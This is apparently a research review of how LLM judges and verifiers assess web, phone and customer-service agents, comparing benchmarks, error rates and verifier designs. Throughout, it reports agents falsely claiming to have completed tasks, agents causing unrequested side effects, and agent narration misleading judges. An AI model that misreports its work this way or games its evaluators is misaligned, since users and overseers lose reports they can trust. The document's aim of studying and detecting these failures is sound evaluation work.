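WebJudge is expensive on long runs because it makes more model calls when there are more screenshots. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots, so each run needs only two calls to a large model. Agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%, and also rose for the three agents whose runs they had kept out of the training data.

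### AgentRewardBench, the 2025 baseline

Lù and colleagues made the first large comparison of judges for web agents. They used 1,302 expert-labelled traces of agents attempting 351 tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++, which has longer office tasks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Llama 3.3 can't read images, so it wasn't tested on VisualWebArena.

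Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges. Three came from earlier work: two versions of Agent Eval Refine, and NNetNav, which reads a summary of how the pages changed. For the other nine, they wrote one simple prompt that includes the agent's reasoning and actions. They ran it on five models with the accessibility tree of the last page, and on four of those models with the last screenshot instead.

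The table shows five of the twelve judges, along with the benchmarks' own scripts. The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of runs a verifier accepts for every 100 that truly succeeded.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Runs accepted per 100 true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
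| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 110 |
| Agent Eval Refine with screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

None of the twelve judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. The scripts were right more often when they accepted a run, but they missed many more successes. A plausible success rate is weak evidence of a good judge. Agent Eval Refine, for example, would have overstated the number of successes by only 6%, although about a third of the runs it accepted had failed.

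Precision also depended on the tasks. The GPT-4o judge given the accessibility tree reached 94.6% on WorkArena but only 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++.

Lù and colleagues read through a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common types:

- Grounding mismatch: the agent misunderstands the page, and the judge relies on its description. A user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots agreed.
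- Misleading reasoning: the agent claims to have done something it hasn't. In a WorkArena++ task, an agent failed several times to filter a list by an ID, then stated that it had succeeded. The judge wrote that the agent had applied the filter.
- Missed details: the judge overlooks part of the instruction. In the cereal task, where the agent stopped after adding the box to the cart, the judge wrote that it had "identified and purchased" the cereal.
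- Misunderstood actions: the judge ignores what an action means. The agent that found a travel time but reported the task as infeasible passed, because the judge noted that the time was on the screen.

Lù and colleagues also tested how much page evidence helps, using a GPT-4o mini judge that always had the agent's reasoning and actions. Its precision was 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor an accessibility tree, 64.5% with the last screenshot, 61.5% with the tree, and 62.1% with both. The tree raised recall more, from 73.9% to 86.1%. They suggest that the extra information distracts the judge, but the differences in precision are small and come from one weak model.

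When this judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time, whatever page evidence it had. So a researcher couldn't have used its reports to find the kettle orders with an unwanted protection plan.

Agents and judges can now use much stronger models than the ones in this test. On the same traces, WebJudge's method improved precision to 73.7% with the same version of GPT-4o that Lù and colleagues had used. Switching the model to o4-mini raised it further to 82.0%, close to the scripts' 83.8%.

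However, WebJudge with o4-mini achieved this precision by rejecting many successful runs. On three of the benchmarks, the agent success rates it reported differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, slightly more than the scripts' 9.8. A developer who wants clean training data might accept losing those runs, but someone who wants to know how often an agent succeeds would do better with the GPT-4o version, which was off by 5.9 points.

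For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 human-labelled runs on phone apps, of which 53% were successes. They adapted Lù and colleagues' judging prompt and ran it on five later models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with accuracy ranging from 82.8% to 89.3%. These figures may overstate accuracy on browser tasks, because phone apps have simpler screens than many websites.

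### Errors specific to images

Some judging errors come from the limits of screenshots. The kettle examples below are invented.

| Problem | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't receive the decisive screenshot | The office address is visible only on the checkout page, which isn't among the last few screenshots | Accepts a failed run |
| The judge misreads small text | The kettle costs $37, but in a shrunken screenshot the price looks like $27 | Accepts a failed run |
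| A filter only looks applied | The agent ticks "Blue" but never clicks "Apply", then reports the cheapest kettle of any colour as the cheapest blue one | Accepts a failed run |
| The page is out of date | The agent changes the quantity from two to one, but the software takes the screenshot before the page updates | Rejects a successful run |
| The evidence is only in the page structure | The home address is further down the confirmation page, where the agent read it without scrolling | Rejects a successful run |

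Agents often get filters wrong. Xue and colleagues attributed 57.7% of Operator's errors to filtering or sorting, such as choosing the wrong range or not applying a filter. To catch these errors, a judge has to notice a small detail on a page that otherwise looks right.

Sharper screenshots seem to make judges more accurate. Wang and colleagues varied the number and resolution of the screenshots given to their own simple judge while keeping its cost roughly constant. With GPT-5-mini, 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution gave 91.2% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth. This fits the idea that judges misread small text, although the larger number of screenshots could also have lowered accuracy.

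Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, investigated why one screenshot judge wrongly rejected runs. They had trained an agent that reads both screenshots and page structure, and they tested it on WebTailBench. The benchmark's own judge relies mainly on screenshots and keeps only a limited number of them. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published a recheck of every run that this judge had failed. They sorted its false negatives by cause:

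- In about 42%, the screenshots couldn't confirm the success, but the page structure that the agent had read contained the necessary facts.
- In about 37%, the full set of screenshots proved that the agent had succeeded, but the judge overlooked some of them. Some of the evidence was in screenshots that it hadn't kept.
- In about 21%, the judge reasoned badly. It invented requirements, misinterpreted evidence or misapplied the benchmark's rules. For example, it failed a valid booking search that found no matches, which the benchmark's rubric counts as a success.

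Better screenshot selection could fix part of the 37% but none of the 42%. The 42% share probably varies by agent, because an agent that sees only screenshots can't base its answer on facts that appear only in the page structure.

Liu and colleagues give only these percentages, not the number of false negatives, so the breakdown doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. They also don't report rechecking the runs it accepted. They had a stake in the outcome, because the recheck was their reason for scoring their own agent with a different judge.

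They call their replacement aware of the page structure, but the inputs they list are the agent's final response and the last four screenshots. If the judge receives nothing else, it can get facts from the page structure only through the agent's answer, which Xue and colleagues had left out because it is often unreliable. Giving the judge the relevant part of the page structure would let it check the answer.

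Page structure doesn't always improve a judge's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added only a list of screen elements to three screenshots, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The extra text helps in runs where the screen doesn't show the answer, but an average that includes many other runs can hide that benefit.

### How 2026 models perform

The broadest test of judges is OSReward, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in July 2026. It contains 1,019 human-labelled runs on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. The agents came from four model families and succeeded in 43% of the runs. Sun and colleagues gave each of 27 judge models the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the last five screenshots. The judges' prompt included a strict rule that the human annotators also followed: a correct answer fails if the agent didn't obtain or verify it during the run.

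The table shows six of the judges. Sun and colleagues report the shares of successes and failures that each judge classified correctly, and the error rates and precision can be calculated from these.

| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Accuracy on hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 86% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 85% | 67.3% |
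| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 83% | 61.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 83% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 70% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 59% | 31.1% |

GPT-4o's precision is about 70% here, almost the same as in Lù and colleagues' test. The match is partly a coincidence, because the runs and success rates differ. But the comparison within this table does show progress, since about 30% of the runs that GPT-4o accepted were failures, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.8.

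The hard subset contains 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of the successes and about 70% of the failures. Because failures make up 70% of the subset, a judge that rejected every run would match that accuracy while recognising none of the successes. GPT-4o recognised only 17% of the failures. Sun and colleagues chose these runs for their difficulty, so the low scores are weak evidence of accuracy on an ordinary mix of tasks.

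Accepting an unfinished task was the most common mistake for every judge and made up two-thirds of all errors. On the hard runs, judges were also worse at catching failures caused by misreading the screen than planning failures, which are easier to see in the agent's text.

Changing the screenshots had little effect on overall accuracy. When Sun and colleagues sent the judge the last three screenshots instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Varying the number from one to sixteen produced no clear trend. Each change in the screenshot settings reversed 5–7% of individual verdicts, but rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, reversed 6–9%. Removing the agent's text had a much larger effect.

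This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' finding that selecting screenshots carefully helps. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues' judges could read about earlier steps in the agent's text, while the WebVoyager judge had only screenshots and the final answer. The newer models may also perform better with limited evidence. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs. Sun and colleagues note that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but a judge can give only two verdicts, so a pool of very lenient and fairly strict judges will usually include the right verdict by chance.

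Training worked better for small models. Sun and colleagues trained an open judge with 9 billion parameters on nearly 100,000 judgments that strong models had agreed on. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, and its false positive rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0%. But it also rejected more successful runs, and its false negative rate rose from 1.1% to 13.4%. Judging the whole benchmark costs about $1.36 with the trained judge, compared with about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8.

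The main accuracy figures combine all the platforms, so they don't show exactly how well each judge does on websites. Sun and colleagues also compared the judges with WebArena's scripts, and the best judges agreed with the scripts about 84% of the time. Some of the disagreements are probably script errors, since the scripts miss many successes.

### When judges do well

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues reported much closer agreement between a judge and scripts in *Back to Basics* (October 2026). They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 self-hosted websites with 369 tasks. Each task consists of small skills, such as setting a filter or submitting a form. A script and a judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash both check every required skill, and the agent must pass all the skills to complete the task.

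Ten agents produced 3,689 runs. The judge and the scripts agreed on the outcome of 93.1% of them (kappa 0.85). People then reviewed 120 runs, which Pham-Dinh and colleagues weighted to represent the full set.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and scripts, 3,689 runs | 93.1% | 0.85 |
| Judge and human reviewers, 120 runs | 92.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripts and human reviewers, 120 runs | 88.9% | 0.77 |
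| Two human reviewers | — | 0.86 |

The judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. It did about three points better than the scripts, but with only 120 reviewed runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Several features of the setup made this judge's task easier than judging a run on a live website. The most important is probably the server's request log, which the judge received along with the screenshots. In one task, the agent has to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a particular café. One agent opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any". A judge with only screenshots would have to find the page with the filter and read its setting correctly, while a judge with the request log can check whether the browser ever sent a search with a minimum rating of 4.0.

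The judge also had a written rubric for each skill, so it didn't have to work out what counted as success. The instructions state many of the required steps, which leaves less room for disagreement than a request such as "find me a good café nearby". The websites are synthetic and run on the researchers' own server, so CAPTCHAs and changing pages can't interfere.

The agents were small open models that completed 25.5% to 54.7% of the tasks. Their failures may have been easier to recognise than those of a stronger agent that gets almost everything right. In Sun and colleagues' hard set, the failed runs that looked like completed tasks were the hardest to judge.

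Pham-Dinh and colleagues also tested the judge on 549 cases with known answers, and it was right in 98.2% of them. A third of these cases were correct human demonstrations, a third were the same demonstrations cut off before the last required skill, and a third were empty runs in which nothing happened. Even a weak judge should reject an empty run, so the judge's 92.2% agreement with human reviewers is a better guide to how well it judges real agents.

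## Agent narration, judge preference and user satisfaction

The judge in Pham-Dinh and colleagues' test could check a run against the server's request log. Most judges have no such log, and much of what they read is the agent's own reasoning at each step and its closing message. The agent describes the run in the words of the user's request, so its account is easy to match to the task. If the user asked for a blue kettle and the agent writes "I selected blue", a judge can mark the colour as correct without checking a screenshot.

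Lù and colleagues describe grounding mismatches in which the agent's account and its actions share the same mistake, so a judge that compares the two finds no contradiction. Sun and colleagues describe a desktop run that required a "git status" command, which lists the changed files in a software project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account outweighed that evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning on web tasks, while keeping its actions and screenshots fixed, raised judges' false positive rates.

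A judge still needs to read the agent's answer to a question, but it should accept a claim such as "I have placed the order" only if other evidence supports it.

### False success in service and app tasks

In June 2026, Advani published a study of false success on two benchmarks. False success means that an agent claims to have completed a task when it hasn't. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, is the successor to τ-bench and has airline, retail and telecom tasks. The 9,876 τ²-bench traces in the study come from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 1,730 of the runs failed.

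Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. A message with a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a false success, and one with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous. This method could mislabel an agent that truthfully reports one completed change but fails at another. Human labels agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 traces (kappa 0.86), but that sample excluded ambiguous traces.

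The second benchmark is AppWorld, where agents write code to operate email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so the labels don't depend on wording. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, which left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
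|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | — |

These figures are shares of failed runs. False successes make up about 6% of all τ²-bench runs. The AppWorld figure also excludes runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. If the 1,042 such runs by the same two designs count as failures, the share drops to about 49%. A recorded "success" was still poor evidence of completion, because the published counts imply that about 71% of them were wrong.

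The rate ranged from 13% of GPT-5.2's τ²-bench failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can also check the state. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such setting and produced 15 false successes.

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could spot false successes, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In this test, AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run from a comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On τ²-bench, where the comparison group was true successes, no judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt.

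| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | Without any agent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. The table only partly supports this. Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, and they remained poor at the task. Giving the judges the benchmark's list of expected actions didn't help much either. They seem to have had trouble telling from the transcript whether the right changes had happened, whatever the agent claimed.

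The best AppWorld AUROC was 0.54, but it is much weaker evidence against judges. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the comparison group was honest failures. A perfect judge would answer "no" for every run in both groups, so its AUROC would depend only on the confidence it assigned to each "no".

Simple text classifiers, which count words and word pairs and learn which ones tend to accompany false success, did better. On τ²-bench tasks they hadn't seen in training, they reached 0.83 to 0.85. On AppWorld, where they read the sequence of app calls, the best reached 0.95. False successes there typically involved a lot of reading and no change to the data. However, this classifier also separated false successes only from honest failures, so the result doesn't show that it could tell false successes from real ones.

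Advani also reports that a classifier flagging 10% of τ²-bench traces for human review catches 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. These figures aren't comparable, because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on this mix, and it still favours the classifiers. However, the classifiers don't transfer well between domains. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of about 0.70 at best.

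This is a single-author workshop paper about service and app tasks, and Advani leaves open whether the results extend to web navigation. The AppWorld agents used old models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges are older than the best ones that Sun and colleagues tested. *StressWeb* (2026) reports that on web pages the researchers had altered, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. At that ratio, at least 81% of the claims were false, which fits Yin and colleagues' results on altered sites. Anthropic now reports scores for "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

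A judge can disagree with a benchmark's reward without being wrong, because the two may measure different things. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) includes three τ-bench conversations that the reward accepted and a newer judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected. In each, the judge determined that the agent had carried out the customer's request but failed it for breaking a procedural rule. The rejections are therefore wrong only if the question is whether the customer got what they asked for.

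### Judge preference

A judge preference ranks or rates runs by how good they seem to the judge, either a person or a model. Unlike an outcome judgment, it doesn't determine whether any run met the user's goal.

Suppose two agents both fail the kettle task. Agent A orders the blue kettle but sends it to the office, while agent B gives up on the search page. Almost any judge would prefer A's run, and reasonably so, but neither agent met the goal. The same preference could also come from quite different pairs of runs:

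| Agent A's run | Agent B's run | Who met the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue kettle, sent to the office | Gave up on the search page | Neither |
| Blue kettle, sent home | Blue kettle, sent to the office | A |
| Blue kettle, sent home, in 8 steps | Blue kettle, sent home, in 25 steps | Both |
| Red kettle, with a friendly and detailed report | Blue kettle, sent home, with only "Done" | B |

In the last row, the judge is wrong if the question is about the goal, but not if it is about which agent was more pleasant to deal with.

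Collecting more votes doesn't close the gap. Researchers often turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a number β and sets

P(agent i is preferred to agent j) = e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every agent's β leaves all these probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and no value of β corresponds to completing the task.

This holds even if voters care only about whether a run met the goal. Suppose they always choose the run that met it and pick at random when both or neither did. If the runs are independent, an agent with success rate p beats one with success rate q with probability ½ + (p − q)/2. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then wins 60% of its votes against one that succeeds 70% of the time, and so does an agent that succeeds 30% of the time against one that succeeds 10%.

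Average ratings also don't show how often an agent meets the goal. On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent that sends every kettle to the office might get a 4 each time, while another might get a 7 for half its runs and a 1 for the rest. Both average 4, but the first never meets the goal and the second meets it half the time.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies that build customer-service agents often choose between versions by having one language model play the customer and another rate the conversation. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared such ratings with τ²-bench's reward, which mostly tests the final state of the database. The researchers collected about 3,700 retail and airline conversations from 25 agent configurations built on models from six providers.

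Two kinds of LLM rater scored these conversations from 1 to 7. One played a shopper and saw only the messages. The other, a policy-aware judge, also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and had to consider whether the agent had resolved the task. Three people also rated a sample of 150 conversations from the messages alone. A rating of 5 or more counted as satisfied.

| Rater | Share of all rated conversations that failed | Share of satisfied conversations that failed |
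|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| LLM playing a shopper | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Policy-aware LLM judge | 40.2% | 20.0% |

Of the 40 conversations that people were satisfied with, 23 (57.5%) had failed, which matches the failure rate of the whole sample. Satisfaction therefore didn't help predict whether the agent had done the task. Because there were only 40 such conversations, the true share of failures among them could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%. People's ratings for respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return didn't track success either.

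Bodhwani and colleagues told the raters to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and the raters couldn't see the database, so the ratings don't show that people can't recognise a failed task. They resemble a satisfaction survey sent right after a chat, before the customer can check the order.

A conversation can get high ratings even when the agent has not completed the task. In one retail conversation, the customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and told the agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck polyester shirt. The agent listed the options and reported that it had completed both modifications, but it had left one pending order unchanged, so the reward was 0. Both LLM raters gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and the human raters gave it 5.5.

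The policy-aware judge also gave that run full marks, although it could see the tool calls. On average, the judge did much better than the simulated shopper, but it had more evidence and answered a different question, so the comparison can't show which difference helped more.

Bodhwani and colleagues also deliberately weakened a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. One version was limited to six steps, too few to complete any of its tasks. People still rated it 4.6 on average, compared with 4.2 for the standard version, which succeeded 67% of the time. The limited agent was helpful in each message but was cut off before it had to complete the task.

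The policy-aware judge's ratings still put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the reward did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge rated the worse one higher in 31% of pairs. Developers choosing between two versions of the same agent will often face differences that small.

### Users' votes on live websites

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences between web agents directly from users. A user types a task, and two randomly chosen models attempt it on the live web with the same browsing software. The user then sees both answers and an animated recording of each run, marks individual steps as correct or incorrect, and votes for one agent or a tie.

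The study kept 109 votes from 98 paid participants and compared five models. DeepSeek-R1 came first, although it was the only one that couldn't read images. The ranking is very uncertain because there were only about eleven votes for each pair of models. In a separate test on 80 BBC tasks, R1 never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that R1's completion claims won it votes, but it is a reason not to treat its first place as evidence of a high success rate.

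Anupam and colleagues ignored votes that both models were bad, because they wanted to measure partial progress when both agents failed. This suits their purpose, but it removes the only response that would have identified pairs in which neither agent met the goal.

Anupam and colleagues also compared the original votes on 25 tasks with those of new participants and two LLM judges. The new participants' majority vote matched the original 63% of the time, GPT-4o's 68% and o4-mini's 58%. They conclude that there is a sizeable gap between models and people. These figures don't support that conclusion for GPT-4o, which matched the original users at least as often as other people did, though with 25 tasks, each task changes the result by four percentage points. People disagreed mostly about when to call a tie, and once ties were removed, the new majority matched the original vote every time.

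GPT-4o agreed with the original users 79% of the time when it read only the text record of each run, and 48% of the time when it saw only the recording. The text includes the agent's own goals and descriptions of its steps. The users may have relied on this text too, in which case the higher agreement would show that they and GPT-4o trusted the same account. The new participants averaged 57 seconds per comparison, which leaves little time to check two runs.

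Preference data has several advantages over scripts. If a customer asks for "a nice kettle for my sister's birthday", no task writer can store the right answer, but the customer can choose between two suggestions. The person who set the task also knows what they meant. Votes can distinguish between two successful runs when one was quicker or better explained. Because nobody has to write a success test, people who can't program can contribute tasks they care about.

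In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) call preference between two attempts "a different measurement" from a checker's verdict. They describe an arena for desktop and browser agents that they helped to build, but report no results from real votes. Voters can declare both runs unacceptable, which partly makes up for the scores having no zero point.

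## Checks that tell the signals apart

A vote or a rating doesn't settle whether the kettle is on order. To find out, someone has to compare the order with the request. A careful check has six steps:

1. Write the conditions before seeing the run. The customer's message supplies most of them: an order exists for one blue kettle, it costs under $30, it goes to the home address, and the agent has changed nothing else. The reviewer adds that the kettle is new and asks whether the $30 includes delivery. A reviewer who reads the agent's report first may write conditions that the run already meets.
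2. Save the state before the run, including the cart, past orders, addresses, payment methods and subscriptions. Without this record, last month's kettle order can pass for a new one.
3. Read the state afterwards through a channel other than the agent's report. Researchers who host the shop can query its order database. On a live shop, the customer can open the order history in a new browser session, and look again the next day in case the bank has declined the card.
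4. Compare the two states and list every difference. Any change that the request doesn't explain is a possible side effect.
5. Judge each condition separately and cite the evidence, with the agent's own claims ranked last. A claim such as "I selected blue" only tells the reviewer where to look.
6. Send disagreements between graders to people.

In an invented run, the agent reports, "I ordered the blue kettle for $27, delivered to your home." The first five steps could give this result:

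| Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An order exists | The order history has one order that wasn't there before | Met |
| One blue kettle | The order lists one kettle in blue | Met |
| New | The order doesn't give the condition, but a screenshot of the product page says "new" | Met |
| Under $30 | The order total is $27 | Met |
| Home address | The order lists the office address | Not met |
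| Nothing else changed | The account has a new newsletter subscription | Not met |

The run fails because two conditions are unmet. If the reviewer couldn't find the address anywhere, the address condition would be unknown. A run with unknown conditions and no unmet ones should stay undecided, since the agent's claim can't replace the missing evidence.

For the last step, the graders could be a script and an LLM judge. The person who settles their disagreements should decide before seeing either verdict, because people tend to defer to a verdict they have read. That person should also review some runs where the graders agree, since both can make the same mistake. The extra work can be modest. In the MiniWeb test, the judge and the scripts disagreed on 6.9% of 3,689 runs, so a person would have had about 255 to review.

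### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues automated part of this procedure in their Universal Verifier. It works from a trace alone, so it can't read the shop's stored orders, but it does write its conditions first, look for side effects and rank screenshots above the agent's claims. It runs as follows:

1. A language model writes the rubric from the task, without seeing the run. In early versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored it, and the model produced lenient criteria that suited what the agent had done.
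2. The model scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions.
3. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. It keeps the most relevant few for every criterion, and prefers later screenshots in a tie because they are more likely to be up to date.
4. The model records what each selected screenshot shows. It drops criteria whose conditions turned out to be false and corrects any mistaken assumptions in the rubric.
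5. The model rescores the rubric against this visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
7. Another call gives the yes-or-no outcome judgment, separately from the process score. A final step identifies where the run went wrong.

The third step is the main difference from WebJudge, which rates each screenshot's relevance to the task as a whole. Invented ratings for the kettle order show why this matters:

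| Screenshot | Right kettle | Home address | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Product page with "blue" selected | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkout page | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Confirmation page | 5 | 1 | 10 |

If the agent looked at 20 kettles, a single ranking could put their product pages ahead of the checkout page and leave the checkout page out. Ranking the pages separately for each criterion keeps the checkout page because it is the best evidence about the address.

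Scoring the rubric with and without screenshots helps detect invented claims. A model that can see the screenshots may use them to justify something the agent made up, so a difference between the two scores is a reason to check the claim more closely. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%. The research abstract on its screen gave 2.8%, and the verifier caught the mistake.

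The verifier also has rules for missing evidence. If the agent says that a business has no online booking and none of its pages shows any, the verifier accepts the claim. But if the user asks for the highest-ranked team in the NHL's Western Conference and the agent checks only one of the conference's two divisions, the verifier fails the run because the agent never looked at information it should have known existed.

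The side-effect pass is necessary because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. One user asked an agent to compare shipping costs for a car part on two sites, and the agent also added the part to the cart. The rubric had no criterion about the cart, so the separate pass had to catch this mistake.

All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65, most of them to rate the screenshots.

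### The test on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested their own system on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of human-labelled Fara-7B runs that they assembled. Their in-house annotators labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and the Browserbase annotators labelled the other 106, on Online-Mind2Web.

| Verifier | Model | False positive rate, 140 runs | False negative rate, 140 runs | False positive rate, 106 runs | False negative rate, 106 runs |
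|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failed run, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. That makes it better for filtering training data than for measuring success rates. With its error rates on the 140 runs, the verifier would report a success rate of about 28% for an agent that actually succeeds 40% of the time.

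Moving the older judges to GPT-5.2, a stronger model, cut their false positives sharply. But on the 140 runs, it also raised the WebVoyager judge's false negative rate from 24% to 44% and WebJudge's from 33% to 57%. WebJudge's overall agreement with people fell on those runs, from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.33. On the 106 runs, both judges' kappas rose.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design and not its model. Another of their experiments supports only part of this. They ran the Universal Verifier with older models on the 140 runs:

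| Model | Universal Verifier: false positives, false negatives | Older judge with the same model: false positives, false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36%, 12% | WebVoyager judge: 45%, 24% |
| o4-mini | 15%, 25% | WebJudge: 22%, 33% |

The Universal Verifier produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the older judge when both used the same model, so its design helps. But with GPT-4o it still accepted more than a third of the failed runs, so the near-zero false positive rate also depended on a newer model.

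The verifier will probably do worse on other runs. The expert who built it refined it by testing versions on the 140 runs, and the annotators followed guidelines based on the same principles as the verifier. The published error rates also imply that the set contains only about 59 failures, so even if the verifier had made no mistakes on them, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would reach 6%.

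The main comparison uses the labels that annotators gave the 106 runs after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict. Against their earlier, independent labels, the verifier had a false negative rate of 62%, a false positive rate of 5%, and a kappa of 0.39. The published rates imply that the annotators first counted about 29 runs as successes and later only 17. They may have made some of these changes out of deference to the verifier, so its true false negative rate on this set is uncertain and could be well above 31%.

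Rosset and colleagues also had an AI coding agent try to improve the verifier's prompts and code. Its most useful change addressed false negatives by requiring the outcome step to identify a specific serious problem before failing a run that had earned at least 95% of the rubric's points. Small gains are hard to confirm, though, because repeated tests of the same prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

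### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

The Universal Verifier can't detect that a server failed to save an order, because nothing in the trace would show it. In October 2026, *VeriCUA*, a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, described a system that can look for evidence outside the trace. After the agent has finished, the system inspects the computer or phone, writes a list of requirements, and chooses what to check next based on what it has found. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query an app's database, but it can't change anything because the software permits only read commands.

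VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence as attested or asserted. A database record is attested because it shows the state of the task, while the agent's message that it has finished is asserted. An asserted claim can prompt another check, but it cannot establish that a requirement holds.

When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it confirms a requirement if at least one attested reading of stored data supports it. It rejects a requirement only if two separate checks find contradicting evidence. If neither rule settles the matter, it abstains.

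VeriCUA inspects the machine before writing its requirements, while the Universal Verifier writes them from the task alone. Inspecting first is useful because a request to save a note doesn't specify where the app stores its notes. But the verifier also sees what the agent left behind, so it may write requirements that fit that result instead of the task. VeriCUA reduces this risk with a rule that every mandatory requirement must follow from the instruction, though nobody has tested how well the rule works.

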